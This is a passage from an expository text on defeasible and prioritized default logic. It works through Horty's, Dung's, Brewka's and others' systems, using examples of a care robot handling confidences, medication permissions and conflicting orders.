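Suppose "asked" is the only fact. The robot cannot prove "secret" from facts and strict rules alone, so it has to meet the three conditions. It needs a rule for secrecy whose premises hold, and r₁ is one. It must also show that no fact or strict rule proves the opposite, because a defeasible argument should not overturn something certain. The theory has no such fact or rule.

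The remaining rules, r₂ and r₄, are on the other side. The robot could overcome each by showing that one of its premises fails or by finding a superior rule for secrecy. Nothing supports "blackouts", so r₃ cannot yield "danger" and r₂ does not apply. Nothing supports "script" either, so r₄ does not apply. The robot concludes +∂secret.

If "blackouts" is added as a fact, the robot proves "danger" with r₃, which makes r₂ applicable. The only rule against ¬secret is r₁, and r₂ is superior to it, so the robot concludes +∂¬secret. Without the ranking, r₁ and r₂ would block each other and the robot could prove neither secret nor ¬secret. Defeasible logic would still give it a single set of conclusions, whereas the same conflict produced two extensions in Reiter's default logic.

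In the final case, "script" replaces "blackouts". The defeater rule r₄ now blocks "secret", and no rule is superior to it, so the robot cannot prove "secret". It cannot prove ¬secret either, because that would require a strict or defeasible rule for ¬secret, and the premise of the only such rule, r₂, is missing. The robot uses defeater rules only as objections to a conclusion, never as support for one, so a defeater rule cannot establish the opposite of what it blocks.

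Defeaters are useful for writing permissions. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, consider a ban on U-turns at traffic lights that does not apply where a sign permits them. If a designer writes the sign as a defeasible rule that overrides the ban, every driver who sees it has a duty to make a U-turn. Writing it as a defeater lifts the ban without creating that duty.

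Condition 3 also lets different rules defeat different opponents. A platypus is a monotreme and has fur, which are reasons to think it is a mammal, but it also lays eggs and has a bill, which are reasons to think it is not. If being a monotreme outranks laying eggs, and having fur outranks having a bill, then neither favorable rule defeats both objections, but together they do. Logicians call this team defeat. Unlike the forces to which Ross compared duties, these reasons do not add up. Ten weak reasons for secrecy cannot outweigh one strong reason against it unless one of the ten outranks the strong reason.

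Another limitation is that circular rules can prevent the robot from reaching a conclusion. Suppose the designers add that a danger sets off the alarm and that the alarm indicates a danger. When the woman asks for secrecy and nothing is wrong, the robot cannot prove that there is a danger. But it cannot prove −∂danger either, because that requires −∂alarm, which in turn requires −∂danger. It therefore cannot dismiss r₂ and reaches no conclusion about the secret. Antoniou and colleagues point out that a variant of the logic that treats failure differently can conclude that statements supported only by such a loop are unprovable.

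### Speed and its price

Unlike Reiter's default logic, defeasible logic lets the reasoner work forward from the facts without guessing. Maher proved in *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity* that a program can compute every conclusion of a theory without variables in time proportional to the theory's size.

His algorithm first rewrites the theory without defeater rules or rankings, which makes it longer by at most a constant factor. When the program proves a statement, it deletes that statement from the premises of the remaining rules. A rule with no premises left supports its conclusion, though the program still has to check for support for the opposite conclusion. When the program shows that a statement is unprovable, it deletes every rule that has the statement as a premise. It deletes each premise and each rule at most once, so the total work grows in proportion to the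 theory's size.

The result does not extend to rules with variables. *Rethinking Defeasible Reasoning* (2020) reports that a closely related logic also has linear complexity without variables, but exponential complexity for arbitrary theories. Designers can replace the variables with the names of the people the robot deals with, but this multiplies the rules. A rule about any three people needs 1,000 copies if the robot knows ten people and any of them can fill each role.

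Defeasible logic also gives up some expressiveness for its speed. Reiter's logic accepts any logical formula as a fact, including "either the son or the daughter has the key", whereas Maher's theories contain only simple statements, their negations and rules that connect them. Because defeasible logic produces only one set of conclusions, it also never yields a floating conclusion. Prakken says people generally regard this inability as a drawback of such systems, although it helps with the conflicting reports about the pill.

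### Taking one default out of consideration

A defeater rule is not quite the same thing as Pollock's undercutting defeater. Suppose the playwright has asked the cast and everyone at their rehearsals not to reveal any lines before opening night. This gives the robot a second reason to keep the line about the husband to itself:

r₅: unreleased ⇒ secret

Discovering the script does not weaken this reason. But r₄ counts against the conclusion "secret" itself, whichever rule supports it, so it blocks r₅ as well as r₁. The designers can fix this by adding r₅ > r₄, but they must remember to do the same for every new reason for secrecy.

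John Horty has a more precise method. He gives each default a name and adds statements of the form Out(d), meaning that the default named d is out of consideration. A default applies only if the reasoner's conclusions do not include the statement that it is out. If d₁ is the name of the default about the woman's request, one can write the effect in Reiter's notation:

δ₁ = (Asked : Secret ∧ ¬Out(d₁)) / Secret

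δ₄ = (Script : Out(d₁)) / Out(d₁)

With Asked and Script as facts, δ₄ adds Out(d₁), which contradicts the justification of δ₁. The only extension is Th({Asked, Script, Out(d₁)}), which contains neither Secret nor ¬Secret. If the designers add a default for the playwright's request, that default still applies, because Out(d₁) blocks only the default about the woman's request.

Pollock noted that his reasons correspond closely to Reiter defaults whose justifications list the negation of every defeater. Designers who use such a list have to rewrite the default each time a new defeater comes up. Horty's method lets them leave δ₁ as it is and add another default that concludes Out(d₁). They should make sure that no default concludes its own exclusion, because the theory could then have no extension, as with the rule about informing the doctor.

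### Arguments that defeat other arguments

A default that excludes another default can itself meet an objection. Suppose the robot discovers that the date on the script is a week later than the conversation, and that the woman wrote the play herself. She was not rehearsing when she spoke. She confided in the robot and afterwards used her own words in a scene. The robot then has three arguments:

- A: Keep quiet, because the woman asked for secrecy.
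- B: Her request does not count, because she was reading from a play.
- C: She cannot have been reading from the play, because she wrote it later.

Suppose argument C attacks argument B, and B attacks argument A. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, proposed a general theory of which arguments to accept in such cases. The theory leaves out the arguments' content and represents them as points in a graph, with an arrow from each argument to those it attacks. An argument is acceptable with respect to a set of arguments S if every argument that attacks it is attacked by some member of S. Prakken notes that many non-monotonic logics, including default logic, can be reformulated in these terms.

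The grounded extension is the most cautious set of arguments to accept. To compute it, the robot starts with the empty set and repeatedly adds every argument that is acceptable with respect to the set, until nothing changes. Only an argument that nothing attacks is acceptable with respect to the empty set, so the robot first adds C. A then becomes acceptable because C attacks B, the only argument that attacks A. The grounded extension is therefore {A, C}, and the robot keeps the secret.

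Logicians call this reinstatement. C defeats B, which had defeated A, so A stands again. If we add a fourth argument, D, that the date is only the printing date, the computation starts from {D} and ends with {B, D}. C and A are no longer accepted, so the woman's request no longer binds the robot.

When two arguments attack each other and nothing else attacks either of them, the computation has no unattacked argument to start from. If nobody has ranked the request for secrecy and the danger to the grandson, they are such a pair, and the grounded extension is empty. Dung also defined less cautious extensions, which would give the robot two sets, one for each argument, much as Reiter's definition does.

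Horty doubts that reinstatement is always correct. In one example, Microsoft employees tend to be millionaires, new employees tend to have less than half a million dollars, and new employees in a certain department tend to have at least half a million. The rule for the department defeats the rule for new employees. If that defeat reinstates the rule for employees in general, one concludes that a new employee in the department is a millionaire, which is not a reasonable guess.

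Prakken agrees about the example but blames the way the rules are written. Being a new employee should undercut the generalization about employees, whatever the person's department. He does not think moral reasons always work this way. Suppose theft deserves up to six years in prison, theft out of poverty should never bring more than three, and theft during a riot must bring more than four. If the rule about riots is the strongest and the general rule the weakest, a poor person who steals during a riot should get more than four and up to six years. The upper limit comes from the general rule, which poverty had outweighed but not undercut, so reinstatement gives the right answer here. Designers who write a moral exception have to decide whether it outweighs the general rule or removes its force, because the difference may not show up until something defeats the exception.

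### Ambiguity blocking and ambiguity propagation

The robot must also decide what to do when another question depends on a conflict it cannot resolve. Suppose it needs permission to hand out medicine, and at bedtime it has permission to give the woman her sleeping tablet unless she has already taken it. The nurse left a note saying that she has, but according to the dispenser's log, nobody has opened the dispenser all day. Neither source is more reliable.

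m₁: note ⇒ taken

m₂: log ⇒ ¬taken

m₃: bedtime ⇒ mayGive

m₄: taken ⇒ ¬mayGive

m₄ > m₃

Antoniou and colleagues call a statement ambiguous if one chain of reasoning supports it, another supports its negation, and the superiority relation does not resolve the conflict. "Taken" is ambiguous here. Under the proof conditions above, the robot shows that it can prove neither "taken" nor its negation. Since "taken" is unprovable, m₄ does not apply, and nothing else opposes m₃. The robot concludes that it may give her the tablet, even though one of its two sources indicates that this would be a second dose. Logicians call this ambiguity blocking, because the ambiguity of "taken" does not affect whether the robot may give the tablet.

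Ambiguity propagation changes the proof conditions in only one way, which is that the robot may no longer dismiss an opposing rule merely because it cannot prove the rule's premises. The rule still counts against the conclusion as long as its premises have some support that no superior rule defeats. The nurse's note supports "taken", so m₄ counts against "mayGive", and m₃ does not outrank m₄. The robot therefore cannot prove that it may give the tablet. It cannot prove ¬mayGive either, but it needs permission, so it does not give the tablet.

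The robot does not accept the argument from the nurse's note to ¬mayGive, but that argument can still undermine another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a zombie argument. Pollock likewise holds that an argument caught in an unresolved conflict remains "infectious". The grounded extension also excludes the argument for giving the tablet, because that argument is attacked and the robot has accepted nothing that could defend it.

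Antoniou and colleagues suggest that propagation might be preferable when a wrong conclusion would do serious harm, since it leads to fewer conclusions. They also prove that anything that can be established with propagation can be established with blocking. But when a machine has to act, drawing fewer conclusions is not always safer. Suppose the woman falls, and the robot ought to call an ambulance unless somebody already has. A neighbor says that she called one, but there is no call in the telephone log. With blocking, the robot can establish that it has a duty to call, but with propagation it cannot, and the woman may be left lying on the floor. As with the vitamin and the blood thinner, the two cases differ only in the harm a mistake would do.

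*Annotated Defeasible Logic* (Governatori and Maher, 2017) lets designers use both blocking and propagation in one theory. In its example, the law presumes a defendant innocent, and two equally reliable pieces of evidence conflict about whether he was responsible. Another rule grants compensation to anyone found innocent, and by default nobody else receives it. With blocking throughout, the court finds him not guilty and has to compensate him, although nobody has refuted the evidence against him. With propagation throughout, the court reaches no decision on guilt or compensation. Governatori and Maher want him to receive no compensation, because the court has not established his innocence beyond reasonable doubt. They get this result by annotating the premise of the compensation rule so that innocence has to be provable with propagation, while the rest of the reasoning about compensation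 uses blocking.

The care robot's designers could do the same. They could let the robot hand over a tablet only if its permission to do so holds under propagation, and have it call an ambulance if the duty to call holds under blocking. They would have to choose a standard for each premise by asking which mistake would be worse.

Pollock would rather keep such questions out of the logic. He thinks a reasoner with equally good evidence on both sides should believe neither, and that deciding what to do is a separate task. If two picnic sites seem equally good, a person can reasonably pick one at random, since either is better than no picnic. But if the evidence for two diseases is equally strong and treating the wrong one would make the patient much worse, it may be best to treat neither for now. On this view, the robot should record that it does not know whether the woman has taken her tablet,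 then compare the expected results of its options. To do this, it needs estimates of how likely and how harmful each outcome is, and many designers turned to rules because they had no such estimates.

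## How priorities settle conflicts between defaults

Designers who think that a danger to somebody else matters more than keeping a confidence can rank the default about danger above the one about confidentiality. Logicians agree on how a ranking should settle a conflict this simple, but disagree about cases in which following one rule makes another apply. One of the standard accounts is the prioritized default logic that John Horty presents in *Reasons as Defaults* (2012).

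### Horty's definitions

In *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, Horty calls the triple (W, D, <) a fixed-priority default theory. W and D are again the facts and the defaults, and δ < δ′ means that δ′ has priority over δ. Priority is transitive, no default has priority over itself, and some pairs of defaults can be unranked. Horty writes a default with premise X and conclusion Y as X ⇒ Y, which corresponds to the normal default (X : Y) / Y in Reiter's notation.

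In Reiter's logic, one guesses a set of conclusions and checks it. In Horty's, one guesses which defaults to rely on. Any subset S of D is a scenario, and Conc(S) is the set of its defaults' conclusions. Relative to S, a default is

- triggered if W ∪ Conc(S) implies its premise;
- conflicted if W ∪ Conc(S) implies the negation of its conclusion;
- defeated if some triggered default has priority over it and the conclusion of that default, together with W, implies the negation of its own;
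- binding if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated.

A scenario is stable if it contains exactly the defaults that are binding relative to it. Horty treats the premise of a triggered default as a reason, and binding defaults as those that provide good reasons.

In the driving case, δ₁ is Confided ⇒ Secret, δ₂ is Danger ⇒ ¬Secret, and W contains both Confided and Danger. The designers add δ₁ < δ₂. There are four scenarios to check:

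| Scenario | Triggered | Conflicted | Defeated | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | δ₁, δ₂ | none | δ₁ | δ₂ |
| {δ₁} | δ₁, δ₂ | δ₂ | δ₁ | none |
| {δ₂} | δ₁, δ₂ | δ₁ | δ₁ | δ₂ |
| {δ₁, δ₂} | δ₁, δ₂ | δ₁, δ₂ | δ₁ | none |

Only {δ₂} contains exactly the defaults that are binding in it, so the robot does not keep the secret. If Danger is missing from the facts, nothing triggers δ₂, so its higher rank has no effect and {δ₁} is the only stable scenario.

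Without the ranking, no default is defeated, and {δ₁} and {δ₂} are both stable and produce the same two extensions as Reiter's logic. Andersen and Rendsvig, in *Believing in Default Rules*, cite a theorem of Horty's: if the number of defaults is finite, every extension of a ranked theory is also a Reiter extension of the same theory without the ranking. A ranking can therefore eliminate extensions but not add them.

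Besides stability, Horty requires that the reasoner be able to build a scenario up from the facts. Otherwise the robot could rely on both the rule that a danger sets off the alarm and the rule that the alarm indicates a danger. Each conclusion would trigger the other default, so the scenario would be stable even though nothing had happened. Let S₀ be empty, and let Sᵢ₊₁ contain every default that is triggered relative to Sᵢ and neither conflicted nor defeated relative to S. S is proper if it is the union of all the sets in this sequence. In the alarm example the facts trigger neither default, so every set in the sequence is empty and only the empty scenario is proper. An extension is everything that follows from W and the conclusions of a proper scenario.

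In Reiter's logic, a theory with only normal defaults always has an extension, but ranking the defaults can remove that guarantee. Suppose a robot has one rule to leave the hall light on at night and a higher-ranked rule to turn off any light that is on. If the robot relies on the first rule, it triggers the second, which defeats the first. If it doesn't, nothing defeats the first rule, so the robot ought to rely on it. Neither scenario is stable, so the theory has no extension. Horty suggests that one could restrict the form of the rules, generalize the definition, or accept such cases.

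He also revised the definition of defeat in a later chapter of his book. In one example that shows the difference, the robot has time for only two of three errands, and fetching a prescription and mailing a hospital form both rank above buying a newspaper. Under the original definition, neither important errand defeats the newspaper because neither rules it out by itself, so the robot may buy the newspaper and leave the form at home. Under the revised definition, the two important errands defeat the newspaper, because several triggered defaults can together defeat a weaker one, and the reasoner may drop scenario members that rank below all of them before checking for consistency.

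This revision also affects reinstatement. Under the original definition, a defeated default can still defeat others, so the new Microsoft employee in the well-paid department does not count as a millionaire. Under the revised definition he does, unless someone adds a rule that excludes the generalization about employees.

Horty's logic also cannot reason by cases, however the defaults are ranked. Suppose the robot ought to call the nurse if the woman has taken her tablet twice, and also if she has missed it. If the robot knows that one of these happened but not which, neither default is triggered, and the logic yields no duty to call. Andersen and Rendsvig propose a logic in which even an untriggered default X ⇒ Y supports the belief "if X, then Y", so the robot can reason by cases. But this logic also produces some false beliefs. Someone who accepts that struck matches light will also believe,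 until they learn otherwise from experience, that a wet match will light when struck.

### The order puzzle

Suppose that the woman's grandson, her daughter and her doctor all give the robot orders. The daughter outranks the grandson, and the doctor outranks both. It is winter, and they have given these orders:

h₁: Winter ⇒ Heat (the grandson wants the heat on in winter)

h₂: Winter ⇒ ¬Open (the daughter wants the window closed in winter)

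h₃: Heat ⇒ Open (the doctor wants the window open whenever the heat is on)

The ranking is h₁ < h₂ < h₃, and the only fact is Winter.

A greedy procedure applies the highest-ranked default it can at each step. It cannot start with h₃, because the heat is not on yet. It applies h₂ and keeps the window closed, then applies h₁ and turns on the heat. This triggers h₃, but h₂ already requires the window to stay closed, so the robot disobeys the doctor, who has the most authority.

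Under Horty's definitions, the greedy scenario {h₁, h₂} is not stable, because turning on the heat triggers h₃, which has priority over h₂ and defeats it. The scenario {h₁, h₃} is stable, since the robot turns on the heat and opens the window, which leaves h₂ both conflicted and defeated. It is also proper, because Winter triggers h₁ and Heat then triggers h₃. None of the other six scenarios is stable.

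Andersen and Rendsvig describe a third answer, from a version of input/output logic, which treats norms as rules that take facts as input and give obligations as output. This version selects the best-ranked set of orders whose results are compatible. Here that set contains the doctor's and the daughter's orders, so the robot keeps the window closed and has no duty to turn on the heat.

| Heat | Window | Whose order the robot disobeys | Method |
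|---|---|---|---|
| on | closed | the doctor's | greedy procedure |
| on | open | the daughter's | Horty's definitions |
| off | closed | the grandson's | input/output logic |

Gerhard Brewka's prioritized default logic of 1994 gives the greedy answer, but he had changed his mind by 2000, and the method of Brewka and Eiter (2000) gives the same result as Horty's. Their method tests a candidate extension by discarding every default whose premise is not in it, deleting the premises of the rest, and applying the remaining defaults from the highest ranked to the lowest. The candidate passes if the result matches it. For the greedy candidate, all three premises hold, so the doctor's order goes first and the window opens. This differs from the candidate, so the candidate fails. The candidate with the heat on and the window open passes because the procedure returns it unchanged.

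Delgrande and Schaub (2002), in *Expressing Preferences in Default Logic*, find fault with the puzzle's ranking rather than the greedy procedure. They distinguish a descriptive ranking, which indicates how desirable it is for each default to apply, from a prescriptive one, which gives the order in which to apply them. For example, a mathematician may care more about a theorem than about the lemma it depends on, but still has to prove the lemma first. On the prescriptive reading, which they prefer, the puzzle's ranking makes little sense. The doctor's order can only apply after the robot has followed the grandson's, so the designers should have put the grandson's first.

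Delgrande and Schaub's own system gives no answer to the puzzle. The robot may consider a default only after it has applied every higher-ranked default or ruled it out. To rule out the doctor's order, the robot has to assume that the heat stays off. It can then follow the daughter's order and the grandson's, but the grandson's order turns the heat on and contradicts the assumption. This leaves no extension, for the same reason that the rule about informing the doctor leaves none in Reiter's logic. Delgrande and Schaub think a prescriptive ranking has the advantage of making designers work out what should happen in what order, whereas a descriptive one may be just a "wish list".

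If the designers move h₁ to the top, the robot following the greedy procedure turns on the heat and opens the window, as Horty wants, but the grandson does not outrank the doctor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Horty with showing that the original ranking makes sense if the defaults are read as conditional orders. In his version, a subordinate may disobey an order only to follow a conflicting one from somebody higher up. The robot may therefore open the window against the daughter's wishes because the doctor ordered it, but it has no such excuse for disobeying the doctor.

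This seems right when the ranking represents authority. If it represents how much each outcome matters, there is a case for leaving the heat off, because only the least important order goes unfulfilled, though the woman may be cold. In *Prioritized Conditional Imperatives*, Hansen considers the puzzle unresolved by earlier approaches and makes a new proposal.

Horty has also found a case that his revised definition of defeat handles badly. The grandson wants the robot in the bedroom tonight, and the daughter wants it in the kitchen. The doctor orders that if the robot is in the bedroom, it must not be in the kitchen, which is pointless because it cannot be in both rooms. The daughter outranks the grandson, so one would expect the robot to go to the kitchen. The revised definition allows this, but it also allows the bedroom. In the bedroom scenario, the daughter's order contradicts the doctor's,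 so it cannot defeat the grandson's. Andersen and Rendsvig compare whole scenarios and conclude that the bedroom is the only reasonable choice. I find that hard to accept, because a pointless order from the doctor should not let the grandson overrule the daughter.

### Where a ranking comes from

Specificity is the only source of priority that designers can often identify from the rules themselves. If every penguin is a bird, a rule about penguins is more specific than a rule about birds and should prevail when the two conflict. Logicians call this strong specificity when the connection between the two classes has no exceptions, and weak specificity when the connection is itself a default. For example, university students are usually adults, and adults usually have jobs, but students usually don't. The rule about students prevails even though some students are not adults.

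Delgrande and Schaub point out that specificity and ordinary preference differ in what follows when the top-ranked rule fails. Animals normally walk, birds fly and penguins swim. If a particular penguin is afraid of water, we do not fall back on the rule for birds and conclude that it flies. But if people in northern Quebec normally speak Cree, and a particular resident doesn't, it is reasonable to fall back on the next default and assume that she speaks French. A care robot needs both patterns. If it cannot reach a patient's daughter in an emergency, it should try the son. If it cannot give the reduced dose meant for patients with kidney disease, it must not give the normal adult dose instead.

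When two sources disagree, one can rank them by their past reliability. In legal systems, a higher law prevails over a lower one, and a later law over an earlier one. These principles can conflict, as when a town passes a rule that contradicts an older national statute. Delgrande and Schaub note that authority then takes precedence over recency, so lawyers rank the principles as well as the laws.

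None of this helps with the danger to the grandson. Confidences and dangers overlap, but neither is a special case of the other, and there may be no law or record of reliability to settle which matters more, so somebody has to make a moral judgment. In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) make such a judgment for a simulated delivery robot that reaches a narrow bridge. The robot ought to wait if somebody is on the bridge, because it might push the person into the water, and it ought to rescue anybody who is drowning. Baum and colleagues assume that rescuing has priority. If the robot can do both, both defaults are binding. If it can reach the drowning person only by crossing the occupied bridge, only the default to rescue is binding. Horty's logic correctly derives this from the ranking, but it does not justify the ranking.

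### Chains of rules

A conclusion often depends on several defaults of different strength. According to Pollock's weakest-link principle, when two arguments conflict, one should prefer the argument whose weakest default is stronger. This makes sense for evidence, because a conclusion is no more secure than the weakest step it depends on.

It can go wrong when the steps include duties. Suppose the woman has a rash and a prescription for penicillin:

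r₁: Rash ⇒ Allergy

r₂: Prescribed ⇒ Give

r₃: Allergy ⇒ ¬Give

A rash is weak evidence of an allergy (r₁), a prescription is a fairly good reason to give the drug (r₂), and an allergy is a very strong reason not to (r₃), so the ranking is r₁ < r₂ < r₃. The argument for giving penicillin uses only r₂, while the argument against it depends on the weaker r₁, so the first argument prevails. Nothing opposes r₁ itself, so the robot concludes both that the woman is allergic to penicillin and that it ought to give her penicillin.

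This example has the same structure as the order puzzle. The weakest-link principle gives the greedy answer, which is to give the drug, while under Horty's definitions the robot should withhold it. The weakest-link principle also violates Cautious Monotony. If the robot stores "Allergy" as a fact, the argument against giving the drug no longer needs r₁, and the robot reverses its decision without having learned anything. Part of the problem is that a single ranking treats two kinds of strength as the same. r₁ ranks low because it is unreliable, whereas r₂ and r₃ are ranked by how much the duties matter.

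Deleting all the weak defaults, as a cautious designer might, would make the robot in this example less cautious, since without r₁ it has no reason to withhold the penicillin. Thomason, in *Reasons as Defaults*, a review of Horty's book, makes the general point that refusing to use defaults below some level of confidence can lead a reasoner to conclusions it would otherwise have avoided.

### The drowning problem

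When a stronger rule defeats one default about a case, designers have to consider whether the other defaults still apply. Penguins are exceptional birds because they don't fly, but they still have wings. A logic that does not let us infer this has the drowning problem, in which one exception cancels unrelated defaults.

The robot may have one default against telling the woman's doctor what she confided and another against telling her neighbors. A danger to her grandson defeats the first. In a logic with the drowning problem, the danger makes the whole confidence exceptional, so the robot also loses its duty to keep the matter from the neighbors. Horty's definitions avoid this because they test each default separately. Telling the doctor does not contradict keeping the matter from the neighbors, so the second default is still binding.

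Sometimes, however, an exception to one default should also cancel a related one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by the philosopher Robert Koons to identify these cases by their causal connections. Strong forelimb muscles are causally connected with flight, so learning that a bird doesn't fly is a reason to stop assuming that it has them. Suppose the robot also has a default to reassure the woman that nobody will learn what she told it. That default should be dropped along with the duty not to tell the doctor, but no stronger rule contradicts it. Under Horty's definitions, the robot will therefore reassure her and then call the doctor, unless its designers specify the connection between the two defaults.

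### Rankings that are themselves conclusions

So far the ranking has been fixed in advance. But which of two sources deserves more trust may depend on the circumstances, so Horty lets defaults have conclusions about priority. W can contain statements such as δ₁ < δ₂, along with axioms that make the relation transitive and prevent two defaults from each outranking the other. For any scenario S, the reasoner derives a ranking from W ∪ Conc(S), and S is proper if it meets the earlier definition under that ranking.

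Take the nurse's note and the dispenser's log, which disagree about whether the woman has had her sleeping tablet. Suppose that the log is normally more reliable, but not when the dispenser's sensor has a fault:

m₁: Note ⇒ Taken

m₂: Log ⇒ ¬Taken

p₁: ⊤ ⇒ (m₁ < m₂)

p₂: Fault ⇒ (m₂ < m₁)

The symbol ⊤ stands for a statement that is always true, so p₁ needs no special circumstances. W also contains p₁ < p₂. As long as the robot knows of no fault, the only proper scenario is {m₂, p₁}. In that scenario, the log outranks the note, and the robot concludes that the woman has not taken her tablet.

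Now the robot finds a fault. This triggers p₂, which defeats p₁ and reverses the ranking. The only proper scenario is {m₁, p₂}, so the robot concludes that she has taken the tablet. The fault changes the conclusion only by changing which source takes priority, not by providing evidence about the tablet.

Other systems reach similar results by different methods. In *Reasoning About Priorities in Default Logic*, Brewka first computes Reiter's extensions, which may contain statements about priority. He then keeps only those extensions that can be built by applying the defaults in an order compatible with their own priority statements. Delgrande and Schaub name each default so that ordinary rules can refer to it, then translate the ranked theory into Reiter's logic. Their translation shows that explicit priorities add no expressive power to Reiter's logic, though they make theories much easier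 to write.

### When two defaults have no ranking

Horty does not require designers to rank every pair of defaults. Some may have equal priority, and others may be incommensurable, with no common measure for comparing them. A strict ranking does not distinguish these cases, although they can call for different behavior. A small additional consideration on one side should settle a conflict between exactly equal reasons, but it may not settle one between incommensurable reasons. Andersen and Rendsvig use an ordering that can record two defaults as equal, which distinguishes them from incommensurable ones.

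When two unranked defaults conflict, there are normally two proper scenarios, and the designers have the same options as in Reiter's logic. Baum and colleagues have their agent pick one of the scenarios at random. Horty finds such a choice hard to describe as a relation of logical consequence. Thomason doubts that either the skeptical or the credulous policy suits an agent that has to make plans. Some plans are better than others, so the agent needs a reasoned way of choosing. What several plans have in common may also not be a plan. If one plan is to drive the woman to the hospital and another is to wait with her for the ambulance, they may share only the step of fetching her coat.

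### Several weak reasons against a strong one

In Horty's logic, as in defeasible logic, weak reasons do not combine to outweigh a stronger one. Horty illustrates the problem with an invitation to a distant relative's wedding at a busy time. You would not make the inconvenient trip to see just one of your aunts, Olive or Petunia, but you would make it to see both. Each aunt's presence is a reason to go, and the inconvenience is a stronger reason to stay home. Because the inconvenience defeats each reason to go separately, the logic's conclusion is that you should stay home even when both aunts attend.

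No ranking of these three defaults gives the right answer in every case. To keep you at home when only Olive or only Petunia attends, the default based on inconvenience has to outrank each aunt's default. But then it also defeats both of those defaults when both aunts attend, so you wrongly stay home.

One reply is to add a default for the combination, so that Olive and Petunia together are a reason to go that outranks the inconvenience. Horty concedes that this only moves the problem, because somebody still has to rank the new default by hand. With ten separate reasons, there are 1,013 combinations of two or more. But writing combinations by hand lets designers allow for reasons whose strengths don't simply add together. If the aunts cannot stand each other, the presence of both might be a reason to stay home.

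In a later paper with a related approach, *Reasoning with Sets of Defaults in Default Logic*, Delgrande and Schaub (2004) show how to make a set of defaults apply together or not at all, and how to state preferences between such sets. Designers could then rank the set containing both aunts above the inconvenience, though they would still have to decide which sets deserve a higher rank.

Andersen and Rendsvig let some reasons accumulate automatically. They compare two sets of defaults by counting those at the highest rank, moving to the next rank only if the counts are equal. Two reasons therefore outweigh one of the same rank, whereas the input/output ordering would treat the two sides as tied. But a single default at a higher rank still outweighs any number at lower ranks. The method therefore does not solve the wedding example, because each aunt is a lower-ranked reason than the inconvenience.

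The most direct reply is to replace the ranking with numbers. If the inconvenience has a weight of 5 and each aunt has a weight of 3, one aunt is not enough to make you go, but two are, because their combined weight is 6. Nobody has to write a rule for the combination, since the reasons add up like the forces to which Ross compared duties. However, this method needs a source for the numbers, and adding them assumes that the reasons are independent. If the son and the daughter both pass on the same advice from the same doctor, a robot would be wrong to count it twice.

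Weights also have the opposite problem from rankings, because if every reason has a fixed positive weight, enough trivial reasons will outweigh any serious one. With a weight of 1,000 for a danger to somebody's life and 1 for a mild embarrassment, 1,001 embarrassments would justify letting somebody die. Designers could prevent this by sorting reasons into tiers, adding weights within each tier, and looking at a lower tier only when the higher ones are tied. But then even a one-in-a-million risk to life would outweigh everything in the tiers below, so the robot would never let the woman go for a walk.

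## From default conclusions to obligations

So far, a conclusion such as Secret has described what the care robot does. Its designers also need to know what the robot ought to do, because it may fail to do it. In *Reasons as Defaults*, Horty derives an agent's duties from extensions. If a theory's only extension contains Secret, the robot ought to keep the secret.

### When duties conflict

Suppose the woman and her husband fall at the same moment in different rooms, and the robot can reach only one of them in time:

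f₁: WifeFell ⇒ HelpWife

f₂: HusbandFell ⇒ HelpHusband

The facts are WifeFell, HusbandFell and ¬(HelpWife ∧ HelpHusband). The designers have no reason to rank one spouse above the other, so there are two extensions. The robot helps the wife in one and the husband in the other.

Thomason explains that Horty derives duties from such a theory in two ways, which correspond roughly to credulous and skeptical reasoning. On the conflict reading, the agent ought to do whatever at least one extension contains. The robot ought to help the wife and ought to help the husband, so it will fail in one duty whatever it does. It has no duty to help both, because no extension contains both.

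On the disjunctive reading, the agent ought to do only what every extension contains. Neither HelpWife nor HelpHusband is in every extension, but HelpWife ∨ HelpHusband is, so the robot's only duty is to help one or the other. *Moral conflict and its structure* (Brink, 1994) defends this view of conflicts that nobody can resolve.

The disjunctive reading gives the robot a usable instruction, which is to help at least one spouse. But once it has helped the wife, it has met all its obligations, even if the husband is still on the floor. The conflict reading does not help the robot choose, but it lets the robot identify the duty it left unfulfilled, and its designers can attach further duties to that, such as calling an ambulance for the husband. A robot could reasonably use the disjunctive reading to decide how to act and the conflict reading to keep track of unfulfilled duties.

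The duty to help one or the other is a floating conclusion, because each extension supports it for a different reason. Accepting it seems harmless here, because the husband's fall casts no doubt on the duty to help his wife, whereas the two letters about the inheritance cast doubt on each other.

But the robot should not treat every disjunctive duty as a free choice. An extension contains all the classical consequences of its members, so if the robot ought to mail a letter, it also ought to mail it or burn it. Logicians call this Ross's paradox. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, point out that burning the letter would fulfill the derived duty. They represent a real choice with separate answer sets, one for each way of fulfilling the duty. The care robot could likewise pick a whole extension and carry it out.

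### Exceptions and violations

Hatschka and colleagues also discuss a well-known set of regulations for holiday cottages:

- There must be no fence.
- If there is a fence, it must be white.
- If the cottage is by the sea, there may be a fence.

The rule about the sea is an exception that defeats the ban, so an owner by the sea may put up a fence of any color. The rule about white paint is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which arises because somebody has violated another duty. An inland owner with a white fence is better off than one with a brown fence, but he has still broken the ban and ought to take the fence down.

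A system that gives priority to specific rules can easily mistake a rule about what to do after a violation for an exception. Suppose fences are banned, but any fence that is built must be white. Having a white fence implies having a fence, so the second rule conflicts with the ban. It also covers a narrower range of cases, just as the rule that penguins don't fly is narrower than the rule that birds do. If the system lets the second rule override the ban, an owner can make an unlawful fence lawful by painting it white. Hatschka and colleagues note that this replaces the original regulation with a different one, under which white fences are allowed.

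Default logic has a related problem. Suppose the robot has already told the neighbors what the woman confided, so the facts are Confided and ¬Secret. The default Confided ⇒ Secret is now conflicted, and no extension contains Secret, so the robot's duty has disappeared because the robot violated it. Every extension contains ¬Secret, so on both of Horty's readings the robot now ought not to keep the secret. A robot that reviewed its own behavior this way would never find that it had done anything wrong.

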